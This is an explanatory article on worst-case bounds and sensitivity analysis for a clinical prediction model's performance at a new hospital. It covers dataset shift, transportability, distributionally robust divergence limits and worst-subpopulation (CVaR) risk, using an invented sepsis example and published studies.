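# Worst-case bounds and sensitivity analysis for a clinical prediction model's performance in an unknown population

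## Why a model's performance at a new hospital may not be a single number

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates the probability of an outcome from a patient's recorded characteristics, such as age, diagnoses, vital signs and laboratory results. Hospitals use these estimates to decide whom to test, watch more closely or treat. A hospital considering a model usually has evidence of the model's accuracy from elsewhere, and accuracy can vary a great deal from place to place.

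Models that predict sepsis, the organ dysfunction that can follow an infection, are a well-documented example of performance that varies between sites. In 2018 the health-records company Epic Systems released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals installed. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared it with its 2022 successor on 227,091 inpatient encounters at four US health systems. The original model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A fifth health system with no outcome data could not tell from these results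 where its own AUROC would fall.

### Loss, risk and a worked example

The source population supplied the labelled data, from patients with known outcomes, on which analysts evaluate the model. The target population is the one in which a hospital will use the model, and nobody has yet observed its outcomes. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) distinguishes two relations between the population a model comes from and the one in which it will be used. Applying a model from Manchester inpatients to inpatients across the UK involves generalisability, because the new population contains the old one. Applying it to primary-care patients, or moving it from one hospital to a separate one, involves transportability.

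A loss is the penalty for one prediction, and risk is the average loss over a population. Clinicians also use "risk" to mean a patient's chance of an outcome, so "outcome probability" is a clearer term for that chance. A common loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, coded as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. For a predicted 20% chance of sepsis, the loss is 0.64 if the patient develops it and 0.04 otherwise. The average of this loss is the Brier score, and lower is better. AUROC is not an average of losses on single predictions, because it compares patients in pairs.

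Suppose a sepsis model distinguishes only two kinds of patient, and hospital B is considering using it based on results from hospital A. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Patients | Share at A | Share at B | Model's prediction | Sepsis probability at A | Average loss at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency arrivals | 80% | 40% | 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| Long-stay inpatients | 20% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |

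The last column is the conditional risk, the average loss among patients of one kind. Hospital A's Brier score is 0.8 × 0.0475 + 0.2 × 0.16, or 0.070. If each kind of patient develops sepsis as often at B as at A, the Brier score at B is 0.115. The model's predictions are exactly right, on average, for both kinds of patient at both hospitals, but B's score is worse because B has more long-stay patients, whose outcomes are harder to predict. The AUROC hardly changes (0.66 at A and 0.65 at B, counting ties as half), so a stable AUROC does not guarantee a stable Brier score.

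Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, use the term "prediction error modifier" for a covariate with which a model's error varies. When its distribution differs between two populations, performance in one is a poor guide to performance in the other, and can overstate or understate it. Wong and colleagues suspect something similar in their own data. The newer Epic model did better at sites where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, and earlier research had found hospital-onset sepsis harder to predict.

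### Covariate, label and conditional shift

Hospitals A and B differ by covariate shift, which means that the mix of patient characteristics differs between them, but patients with the same characteristics have the same outcome probability at both. Epidemiologists call this a difference in "case-mix", as in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022).

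Under label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but the characteristics of patients with the outcome stay the same, as do those of patients without it. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives the example of disease incidence that varies between regions. Label shift generally changes the probability of the outcome for a given patient profile. If sepsis becomes more common and nothing else changes, a patient with a fever and a fast pulse is more likely to be septic than before.

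Conditional shift is any change in the probability of the outcome given the measured characteristics. Differences in how the outcome is measured can cause it. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a review of 27 delirium studies whose assessment methods ranged from structured scales to ward nurses' observation and chart review. The recorded incidence of delirium varied widely as a result. Papers define the term differently. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* reserves "conditional shift" for changes in how patients with a given diagnosis look, and uses "concept shift" for changes in the outcome given the features. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, use "conditional shift" for changes in the outcome given the features, which is the more natural sense for a model that predicts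 outcomes from features.

### Two conditions that give a single answer

Hospital B often has its patients' covariates but not their outcomes. Administrative databases hold the covariates, while the outcome may need a specialised assessment or longer follow-up. The model's risk at B can still be computed from A's outcomes if two conditions hold.

Overlap, which statisticians also call positivity, means that every kind of patient in the target population has some chance of appearing in the source population. Conditional transportability means that, given the measured covariates, the outcome does not depend on which population the patient comes from. If both hold, the target risk is

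$$R_T = \mathbb{E}_T\big[\,\mathbb{E}_S[\,\ell(Y, f(X)) \mid X\,]\,\big]$$

where $S$ and $T$ stand for source and target, $X$ for the covariates, $Y$ for the outcome, $f(X)$ for the prediction and $\ell$ for the loss. The inner average is the conditional risk at the source; the outer one runs over the target's patients. This is the calculation that gave 0.115. An analyst can reach the same figure by weighting each source patient's loss by the density ratio, which says how many times more common that kind of patient is in the target. Here it is 0.5 for emergency arrivals and 3 for long-stay inpatients.

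Steingrimsson and colleagues show that the formula holds even for a misspecified model, provided the relation between covariates and outcome is the same in both populations. For outcomes that are not binary, an equal average outcome given the covariates is not enough, because the loss also depends on how outcomes spread around that average. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh, 2023) also allows $X$ to include covariates that the model ignores. Each added covariate can make conditional transportability more plausible, but it also makes overlap harder to achieve.

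Overlap fails when the target population contains situations that never occurred in the source. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) point out in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* that emergency department data cannot show how a model will perform in intensive care, where events occur that never occur in an emergency department. *Transportability without positivity* (2023) reviews the two usual remedies for the related problem of carrying treatment effects to new populations. Analysts can restrict the target to patients whom the source covers, but this answers a different question from the one the hospital asked. Or they can drop the covariates on which the populations fail to overlap, which is safe only if those covariates matter little. Analysts can in principle detect a lack of overlap, because both hospitals can supply covariates, but checking it across dozens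 of variables is hard.

Conditional transportability can fail because the analyst left out a covariate. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of diagnosing a thickened heart wall from an electrocardiogram. Body mass index affects both the disease and the trace, so the same trace can imply a different probability of disease in a heavier population. In one of the paper's simulations, 40% of source patients had a binary covariate of this sort. A predictor that ignored it did worse than random guessing once more than 80% of target patients had it, while a predictor that included it stayed as good as the best possible one. In another simulation, with different settings, the omission made almost no difference. The effect of omitting a covariate therefore depends on quantities the analyst may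 not know.

A model can also fail because of how a hospital records outcomes. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if the patient showed signs of organ dysfunction and clinicians had ordered a body-fluid culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. Under this definition, two hospitals with identical patients but different ordering habits would record different sepsis rates. Sometimes hospitals differ for unknown reasons. *Validation of prediction models* reports that, among heart-failure patients, the effects of the predictors barely differed between centres, but the baseline probability of the outcome varied substantially.

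### Why the data cannot settle the matter

No amount of covariate data from hospital B can test conditional transportability. The data show that 60% of B's patients are long-stay inpatients, but not how many of those patients become septic. The Brier score is 0.079 if 10% do, 0.115 if 20% do (as at A), and 0.169 if 35% do. The observed data from both hospitals are the same in all three cases.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that even with complete knowledge of the source population and the target's covariates, we can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the target population only if a further assumption fixes the target's outcome probabilities given the covariates. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*,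 make the same point about prediction sets, which list several plausible diagnoses instead of one. Two target populations can agree on everything observable and still need different sets, and data from more unlabelled patients do not help to tell them apart.

Garg and colleagues also show that covariate shift and label shift can fit the same observations and imply different error rates. Suppose 25% of hospital B's patients are long-stay instead of 60%. Under covariate shift, the model's Brier score at B is 0.076. Under label shift, the extra long-stay patients must come from extra sepsis cases. At A, half of septic patients and 17% of the others are long-stay, so sepsis prevalence has to rise from 8% to 23% to produce the new mix, and the Brier score becomes 0.187. A clinician might well reject 23% as absurd, but would be relying on outside knowledge rather than the covariate data.

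Estimation from unlabelled data can still be useful. Garg and colleagues' method, which counts how often a model's confidence exceeds a threshold set on source data, estimated target accuracy two to four times more accurately than earlier methods across image and language benchmarks. But by their theorem it must fail on some shifts, and a hospital cannot tell from the unlabelled data whether it faces one of them.

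A may also have outcomes for only a selected group of patients, because doctors do not order diagnostic tests for everyone. Ulichney and Coston handle these missing outcomes together with covariate shift by assuming that, given the covariates, selection for testing is unrelated to the outcome. In experiments on eICU, a database of intensive-care records, their estimator tracked the true target risk more closely than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. Like conditional transportability, the additional assumption cannot be tested directly.

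### Sampling uncertainty and shift uncertainty

Hospital A's Brier score of 0.070 is an estimate if it comes from a sample of patients. A 95% confidence interval accounts for this sampling uncertainty. Over repeated samples from the same population, 95% of such intervals would contain that population's true value. Sampling more patients from A narrows the interval around A's value, but B's value may lie far outside it. Cross-validation and the bootstrap, the standard tools for checking a model on held-out or resampled data, also assume that training and test patients come from the same distribution, as Subbaswamy and colleagues note. Reweighting to B's patient mix moves the centre of the interval from 0.070 to 0.115, but the interval still assumes conditional transportability.

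In the sepsis results, the two kinds of uncertainty differ greatly in size. Wong and colleagues give the original Epic model a 95% interval of 0.64 to 0.65 at its worst site and 0.83 to 0.85 at its best. Each interval is at most 0.02 wide, but the estimates for the two sites differ by 0.19. The newer model ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, with equally narrow intervals, even though every site had tuned it on local historical data.

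*Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann, 2022) gives a formula that separates sampling error from error due to differences between populations. The formula is for the mean of a normally distributed measurement with a standard deviation of 1. It assumes that the target population is within a distance δ of the source population, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two populations differ. A 95% interval that stays valid for every such target extends $1.96/\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{2\delta}$ on either side of the sample mean. With δ = 0.02, the second term is 0.2. Increasing the sample from 100 patients to 10,000 cuts the first term from 0.196 to 0.020 but doesn't change the second.

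With data from many hospitals, analysts can estimate how much a model's performance varies between them. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for in-hospital death from COVID-19 that researchers tested in 24 cohorts across 16 countries. The pooled AUROC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new cohort ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The interval is less reliable the less the new hospital resembles those already studied, and analysts cannot compute it from a single validation study.

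### Worst cases and ranges

When a model's performance can't be given as a single number, two kinds of answer are still possible. One is a worst-case bound, which is the highest risk the model would have in any of a stated collection of target populations, called an uncertainty set. Suppose the set contains every hospital where at most 90% of patients are long-stay and each kind of patient has the same probability of sepsis as at A. The invented sepsis model's worst-case Brier score is then 0.149. The calculation uses no data from B, so it is useful even before anyone has chosen a target hospital.

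Partial identification finds every value of the risk that is consistent with the data, what is known about a particular target, and the stated assumptions. With B's patient mix known and no assumption about its sepsis rates, the identified range for the Brier score is 0.025 to 0.745, which is too wide to be useful. If clinicians are willing to assume that emergency arrivals become septic at the same rate as at A, and that between 10% and 35% of long-stay patients become septic, the range shrinks to 0.079 to 0.169. Even unlimited data from A would not shrink it further. Sensitivity analysis treats the doubtful quantity, here the sepsis rate among long-stay patients, as a sensitivity parameter and reports the risk at each value. Steingrimsson and colleagues do this in their 2023 paper with an exponential tilt, a one-parameter way of raising or lowering outcome probabilities. Other researchers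 derive ranges from selection diagrams, causal graphs that mark where two populations may differ.

The two answers are closely related, because the upper end of an identified range for risk is the worst-case risk over all the target populations that fit the data and the assumptions.

### Evaluating a fixed model and training a robust one

Both answers concern a model that already exists. Robust training instead searches for a new model whose worst-case risk is as low as possible, so the worst case has to be found repeatedly as the model changes. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) describe evaluation as the narrower goal. They explain that an earlier training procedure for the same kind of worst case had to solve, at every step, an optimisation problem with as many variables as the square of the number of patients, and that its statistical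 accuracy fell quickly as the number of patient attributes grew. Evaluation avoids the repeated optimisation and works on any model, however its developers built it.

That suits a hospital that buys a proprietary model and cannot retrain it, or a regulator that reviews one. Models trained for robustness still need evaluation too. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) compares robust training methods with ordinary training on pooled data by measuring the finished models' AUROC, loss and calibration error in the patient subpopulations where they do worst.

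## Limiting how far the new population may differ from the old one

A worst-case bound is useful only if the analyst limits which target populations it covers. Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of source patients. Its error rate would be 100% at a hospital that treated only patients like those, and the source data cannot rule out such a hospital. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) show in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that, over all possible populations, the worst-case risk equals the largest loss that any single patient could produce. For the invented sepsis model at hospital A, that loss is 0.9025, the squared error when an emergency arrival with a predicted 5% chance of sepsis develops it.

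Distributionally robust optimization is the study of decisions that perform well under the worst probability distribution in a set. Early work, beginning in 1958, mostly defined this set by limiting the mean and variance of the uncertain quantities. But very different populations can share a mean and a variance, so later researchers used sets that contain every population within some distance, called the radius, of a reference population. If the reference is the source population, a radius of zero leaves only that population in the set, and as the radius grows the worst-case risk rises or stays the same.

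*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) points out that an analyst who cares only about the source population can shrink the radius as the sample grows, but one who wants a guarantee for a different population has to keep it fixed.

### Four limits on the density ratio

Four common limits restrict the density ratio, written $w$ below. A "kind" of patient here includes the outcome, so septic and non-septic emergency arrivals are different kinds. The limits therefore apply to the joint distribution of patient characteristics and outcomes, and both the patient mix and the outcome probabilities can shift.

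| Limit | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_S\lvert w-1\rvert$ | Largest difference between the probabilities of any event in the two populations |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence | $\mathbb{E}_S[w\log w]$ | Average logarithm of the density ratio among target patients |
| Chi-squared divergence | $\mathbb{E}_S[(w-1)^2]$ | Variance of the density ratio among source patients |
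| Density-ratio cap | $\max w$ | How many times more common any kind of patient may become |

A cap of 5 is equivalent to letting the target be any subpopulation that makes up at least a fifth of the source. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe this connection.

Total variation gives the simplest bound. "The model makes an error" is an event, so if total variation is at most $r$, the target error rate can exceed the source error rate by at most $r$. The same argument covers any loss between 0 and 1. For each threshold $t$, the probability that the loss exceeds $t$ can rise by at most $r$, and the average loss is the area under these probabilities:

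$$R_T=\int_0^1 P_T(\ell>t)\,dt\;\le\;\int_0^1\big[P_S(\ell>t)+r\big]\,dt=R_S+r$$

With a 10% source error rate and a total variation of 0.05, the target error rate is at most 15%. Kuhn and colleagues also derive the exact worst case, in which patients with the highest possible loss replace the lowest-loss fraction $r$ of the population.

The chi-squared bound depends on how much the loss varies between patients as well as on its average:

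$$R_T\le R_S+\sqrt{r\,\mathrm{Var}_S(\ell)}$$

If two models have the same average loss, the one with more variable losses has the higher bound. For a 10% error rate, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, so a chi-squared divergence of 0.111 allows an error rate as high as 20%.

For error rates, all four worst cases reduce to a calculation with two groups, the patients the model classifies correctly and those it misclassifies. For example, raising the error rate from 10% to 20% requires a KL divergence of 0.2 log(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.9), or about 0.044. *Robust Validation* (2020), which uses such sets to check existing models, similarly reduces its worst-case calculation to a problem with one unknown. The next table gives the limit at which a model with a 10% source error rate reaches each worst-case error rate.

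| Worst-case error rate | Total variation | KL | Chi-squared | Density-ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.044 | 0.111 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.511 | 1.778 | 5 |

The worst-case error rate depends on which divergence is used to measure the radius. A radius of 0.05 allows an error rate of up to 15% under total variation, 17% under chi-squared and about 21% under KL.

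The measures also differ in which shifts they treat as large. If a rare group grows from 1% of patients to 10%, or a common group grows from 40% to 67%, the KL divergence is about 0.14 in both cases, but the chi-squared divergence is 0.82 for the rare group and 0.30 for the common one. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) describes how the worst case under a KL limit tends to put large weights on a few small groups, which a chi-squared limit penalizes more heavily. An analyst who fears that a rare kind of patient will become common at the new hospital therefore has a reason to prefer KL.

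### Computing the KL worst case

Searching over every population within a KL radius $\rho$ looks hopeless, but an equivalent problem, called the dual, has only one unknown, a positive number $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(T,S)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_T[\ell]\;=\;\min_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_S\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\Big\}$$

The right-hand side uses only the losses of source patients, so an analyst can estimate it for a proprietary model from a list of predictions and outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues derive it from general duality theory, but a known inequality is enough to show that the right-hand side is an upper bound. The target average of any bounded function $g$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(T,S)+\log\mathbb{E}_S[e^{g}]$. Setting $g=\ell/\lambda$ and multiplying by $\lambda$ gives the expression in braces.

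Every value of $\lambda$ therefore gives a valid upper bound, and the smallest of these bounds is the exact worst case. With a 10% error rate and $\rho$ = 0.044, $\lambda$ = 1 gives a bound of 20.3%, and the best value, about 1.23, gives 20%. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) notes that this worst case is called entropic value-at-risk in finance.

In the worst-case population, each source patient's weight is proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. In the example, misclassified patients become twice as common and the rest 0.89 times as common. With a loss that takes many values, such as squared error, the weight rises smoothly with the loss and every patient keeps some weight. Under a density-ratio cap, the weight instead jumps from zero for patients with the lowest losses to the maximum for those with the highest.

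### Patients the source never saw

Overlap fails when the new population includes kinds of patients absent from the old one, as when a model developed in an emergency department is used in intensive care. Reweighting the old data can't represent these patients, because their density ratio would require division by zero. KL and chi-squared divergence are infinite for any target population that includes them, so a set defined by either divergence excludes that population however large the radius. The resulting bound doesn't apply to intensive care, even if it looks reassuring.

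A total variation set can include populations with kinds of patients absent from the source, but the bound then assumes the model misclassifies all of those patients. If they make up 5% of the target and the rest match the source, the bound adds 5 percentage points to the error rate. Many papers use a restricted total variation set that also excludes such patients.

The support of a population is the set of patients that can occur in it. The support limit applies even when two populations differ only slightly. Suppose hospital A reports blood lactate to one decimal place, and hospital B's analyser reads 0.05 higher on every sample. No value from B can occur at A, so the total variation distance is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, although the patients are practically identical. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) makes the same point about populations that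 are geometrically close but do not overlap.

A related difficulty is that, if the covariates are continuous, the next patient from hospital A will almost certainly have values that no patient in the sample had. A KL set centred on the sample therefore has zero probability of containing the true population, as *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out. The Hellinger distance has the same problem because it is also based on density ratios. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses this distance but centres the set on the unknown source population and widens the bound to allow for sampling error.

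Wasserstein distance avoids the support limit by measuring how far patients would have to move. Kuhn and colleagues compare the two populations to piles of sand. The distance is the smallest average distance over which one must carry the sand to turn one pile into the other:

$$W_1(T,S)=\min_{\text{pairings}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[d(Z_T,Z_S)\big]$$

where $d$ is a distance between patients and the minimum runs over all ways of matching the source population to the target. In the lactate example, the Wasserstein distance is 0.05.

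Turning this distance into a bound requires assuming a limit on how quickly the loss changes between similar patients. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then $R_T\le R_S+rL$, where $r$ is the Wasserstein radius. Suppose a model's average squared error differs by at most 0.002 between patients one year apart in age, and the error at each age is the same in both populations. The Brier score in a target population at a Wasserstein distance of 10 years is then at most 0.02 higher than in the source, even if the target includes patients older than any in the source. The 0.002 limit has to hold at those ages too, and the source data cannot show whether it does.

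The analyst must also decide how to measure similarity between patients, including how many years of age equal one unit of lactate and how far a ventilated patient is from one who breathes unaided. They must also either define a distance between outcomes or require that the outcome stay fixed. For classification errors, the loss jumps from 0 to 1 when a prediction crosses the decision threshold, so no finite $L$ exists. Weber and colleagues cite a proof that computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard for a common type of neural network, so no efficient exact method is known.

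For convex losses and covariates with no upper limit, Kuhn and colleagues show that the bound $R_S+rL$ is exact, and that one can approach it by moving an ever smaller fraction of patients ever further. Here too, then, populations near the worst case could include a few patients with impossible values, such as an age of 400. Limiting the covariates to possible values excludes such patients.

### Are the bounds too loose to use?

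The main objection to joint sets is that a radius large enough to include a realistic hospital also admits absurd ones. The invented hospitals A and B, which differ only in patient mix, show the problem. The sepsis model's Brier score is 0.070 at A and 0.115 at B. The table gives the smallest limit that includes B and the worst-case Brier score at that limit.

| Limit | Value needed to include B | Worst case, joint shift | Worst case, patient mix only |
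|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.430 | 0.115 |
| KL | 0.38 | 0.321 | 0.115 |
| Chi-squared | 1.00 | 0.281 | 0.115 |
| Density-ratio cap | 3 | 0.205 | 0.115 |

Three of the four joint bounds are worse than 0.25, the score a useless model would always get by predicting 50% for everyone. In the worst population under total variation, 80% of patients are still emergency arrivals, as at A, but 55% of those arrivals develop sepsis instead of 5%. Clinicians would find that sepsis rate implausible, and the patient mix doesn't match B's covariate data.

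For error rates, a joint bound also depends on the model only through its source error rate, so every figure in the earlier table follows from the 10% alone. A model whose errors all fall on elderly patients gets the same bound as one whose errors are spread evenly, although an ageing population would raise only the first model's error rate. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* concludes that, under this kind of limit, no training algorithm can be expected to improve on ordinary error minimisation, because the set of allowed populations is "in a sense too wide". Li and colleagues object more generally that the shifts in distance-based methods are chosen for mathematical convenience and are often hard to interpret.

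These criticisms are strong, but they apply more to letting everything shift at once than to limiting distance. If only the patient mix may change, the worst case in the example falls to B's score, 0.115, under all four limits. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) illustrates the difference with a one-covariate regression. The joint worst case concentrates on individual points with large random errors and greatly overstates the risk, whereas the covariate-only worst case concentrates on a region where the model fits badly and stays close to the true worst-case loss however noisy the outcomes are.

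Restricting the type of shift matters more when the two populations differ more. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) gives an analytical example in which a set of distributions defined only by a general distance has to grow with the shift, so decisions based on it become increasingly cautious. A method that uses the structure of a covariate or label shift avoids this.

The match with B's score is so close because the example has only two kinds of patient, so the mix can get worse in only one way. With many covariates, a set that allows only covariate shift can still be far too wide. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2024) tests this on wine-quality data. It uses data on white wines to set the width of prediction intervals for quality, aiming for the intervals to contain the true value for 90% of red wines. Ordinary intervals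 fall short of 90%, and so do intervals reweighted with an estimated density ratio, because the estimate is imperfect. Intervals that guard against every covariate shift within a KL radius contain the true value for far more than 90% of red wines, but are extremely wide.

Their remedy keeps the KL limit and adds the condition that the true density ratio never falls as the estimated one rises. The estimate then has to rank the kinds of wine correctly by how over-represented they are among reds, but its values can be wrong. With this condition, the intervals reach 90% coverage without becoming excessively wide. A hospital could do the same if it had covariates from its own patients, which it needs to estimate the density ratio.

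Any restriction can also exclude the actual new population. If 35% of B's long-stay patients become septic instead of 20%, B's Brier score is 0.169, above the covariate-only bound of 0.115. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) proposes reweighting to correct for the difference in covariates, which the analyst can observe, and applying a distance limit only to the outcome given the covariates. In the example, the analyst would use B's actual patient mix and let the sepsis probability for each kind of patient differ from A's by up to 5 percentage points, a total-variation limit of 0.05. The worst-case Brier score is then 0.151, compared with 0.430 for the joint total-variation set.

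A 5-point limit would still be too small for a hospital where 35% of long-stay patients become septic. Past differences between sites can inform the choice of limit. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) applies this approach to the results of scientific studies. It estimates the KL divergence of the conditional shift between pairs of existing studies and uses those estimates to set the radius for a new study.

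## The worst-performing subpopulation of a given size

In the invented sepsis example, the smallest density-ratio cap that includes hospital B is 3. This cap is equivalent to letting the target be any subpopulation that makes up at least a third of hospital A's patients. The third that matches hospital B contains all of A's long-stay patients, who are a fifth of its population, and the rest are emergency arrivals. If only the mix of long-stay patients and emergency arrivals may vary, no other third has a worse Brier score.

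Clinicians are unlikely to have a view on whether a KL divergence of 0.38 is plausible. They can more easily say whether a model ought to work for every group that makes up at least a tenth of their patients. Li and colleagues build their evaluation method on this idea. The analyst chooses some variables $Z$, such as age, sex and ward, and a minimum subpopulation share α. A subpopulation with distribution $Q$ qualifies if the source distribution of $Z$ is a mixture of $Q$ and a remainder $Q'$, with $Q$ contributing at least α:

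$$P_Z = aQ+(1-a)Q',\qquad a\ge\alpha$$

The worst-case risk is the highest average conditional risk in any qualifying subpopulation:

$$W_\alpha=\sup_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\mu(Z)],\qquad \mu(Z)=\mathbb{E}_S[\ell\mid Z]$$

A subpopulation can include some of the patients with a given value of $Z$ and leave out others, as the third of hospital A does with emergency arrivals. It differs from the source only in its mix of $Z$, so patients with the same $Z$ have the same average loss in both. The bound therefore covers a new hospital if no value of $Z$ is more than 1/α times as common there as in the source and the model performs as well there for patients with the same $Z$. Data from the source alone can't establish the second condition.

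### The average of the highest conditional risks

The analyst can find the worst subpopulation without a search by ranking patients by conditional risk and taking the top fraction α. If a group of that size included a patient with lower conditional risk than someone left out, swapping the two would raise the group's average. Enlarging the top group would only add patients with lower risks.

Suppose a model's patients fall into five strata of equal size, with error rates of 5, 5, 10, 10 and 30%. The overall error rate is 12%. The worst 20% of patients are the last stratum, with an error rate of 30%. The worst 40% also include one of the strata with a 10% error rate, so their error rate is 20%. The worst 30% include only half of that stratum, so their error rate is 23.3%.

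In general,

$$W_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha q_{1-t}\,dt$$

where $q_{1-t}$ is the conditional risk that a share $t$ of patients exceed. Financial analysts call this tail average the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, and use it to describe the average loss on a portfolio in the worst 5% of cases, for example. It also has a dual formula with one unknown, $\eta$:

$$W_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[(\mu(Z)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}$$

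Here $(x)_+$ is $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. For α = 40% and $\eta$ = 10%, only the last stratum exceeds $\eta$, by 20 percentage points. It contains a fifth of the patients, so the expected excess is 4 points. Dividing by 0.4 gives 10 points, and adding $\eta$ gives 20%, as before. Other values of $\eta$ give higher figures, such as 22.5% for $\eta$ = 5% and 25% for $\eta$ = 20%.

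Every $\eta$ gives a valid upper bound because the average of $\mu$ in a subpopulation is at most $\eta$ plus the average excess over $\eta$. No kind of patient is more than 1/α times as common in the subpopulation as in the source, so the average excess there is at most 1/α times the source's. The bound is lowest when $\eta$ is the cut-off, the conditional risk that separates the worst fraction α of patients from the rest. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which applies CVaR to AI agents, points out that no group of share α or more can have an average above the CVaR, even when ties make the cut-off ambiguous.

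### Choosing the variables that define a subpopulation

The choice of $Z$ can matter as much as the choice of α. If $Z$ contains nothing, every subpopulation has the overall error rate of 12%. If $Z$ is the stratum, the worst 20% have an error rate of 30%. If $Z$ also includes the outcome, and the model gives everyone in a stratum the same prediction, then $Z$ determines whether the model is wrong about a patient, and each conditional risk is 0 or 100%. The worst 20% of patients then include all of the misclassified 12%, so the error rate in the worst 20% is 12/20, or 60%.

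| Minimum share α | Worst-case error, $Z$ = stratum | Worst-case error, $Z$ = stratum and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 12% |
| 80% | 13.8% | 15% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 20% |
| 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 20% | 30% | 60% |
| 10% | 30% | 100% |

If losses are never negative, the average loss in a group that makes up a share $w$ of patients is at most $1/w$ times the overall average. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* uses this bound as a guarantee for subgroups when only the average is known. The values in the last column of the table equal this bound until they reach 100%. Including the outcome in $Z$ lets outcome probabilities shift along with the patient mix, so these figures are joint density-ratio bounds and are just as loose.

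Adding a variable to $Z$ can never lower the worst-case risk, because the analyst can still form every subpopulation that was available before. Leaving out a relevant variable can therefore hide a problem. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, gives an example from the parallel problem of finding the people whom a policy harms most. The example uses data from a French experiment on job-search counselling to study a hypothetical change from a privately run programme to a public one. On average, the change raised re-employment within six months by 1.2 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.35 to 2.8). With the full set of covariates, Kallus found, at 90% confidence, a group of 56% of participants for whom the average effect was negative, but found no significant harm with only four covariates (age, leaving school early, African national origin and living in the Paris region).

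The more familiar alternative is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy across several groups named in advance. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the worst case over target populations that mix the source's groups in any proportions. Accuracy in a mixture is an average over its groups, so it can't be lower than accuracy in the worst group. The worst mixture therefore consists entirely of that group, however rare it is in the source. In CheXpert, one of the four medical datasets in the paper's benchmark, the smallest group has 506 of 167,093 training images, or 0.3%.

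Checking a model's performance in named groups can miss failures that depend on combinations of characteristics. Suppose a model's error rate is 30% for older women and younger men and 10% for older men and younger women, and the four groups are equally large. Each sex and each age group has an error rate of 20%, so checking sex and age separately misses the difference, even though the worst half of patients has an error rate of 30%. Li and colleagues find a real example in a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its error varies far more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone.

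A worst-case average over 20% of patients can look acceptable even if the model fails badly in a group that makes up 1%. If clinicians already know of a vulnerable group, they should check the model's performance in that group separately. They should also look at more than accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms and found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and some other measures, including worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share across classes.

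### The robustness certificate

A hospital may find it easier to say what loss it would accept than to choose α. Li and colleagues turn the calculation round and define a certificate of robustness, the smallest share at which the worst-case risk is still acceptable:

$$\alpha^*=\inf\{\alpha: W_\alpha\le\bar\ell\}$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the highest acceptable loss. Worst-case risk falls as α rises, so the analyst can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. In the five-stratum example, a hospital that accepts a 20% error rate gets α* = 40%. Every subpopulation of at least that size, as defined by the strata, has an error rate of 20% or less. If the hospital accepts only 15%, α* rises to 70%, which means that the model can fail the standard in a group containing most of the patients. A smaller α* is better.

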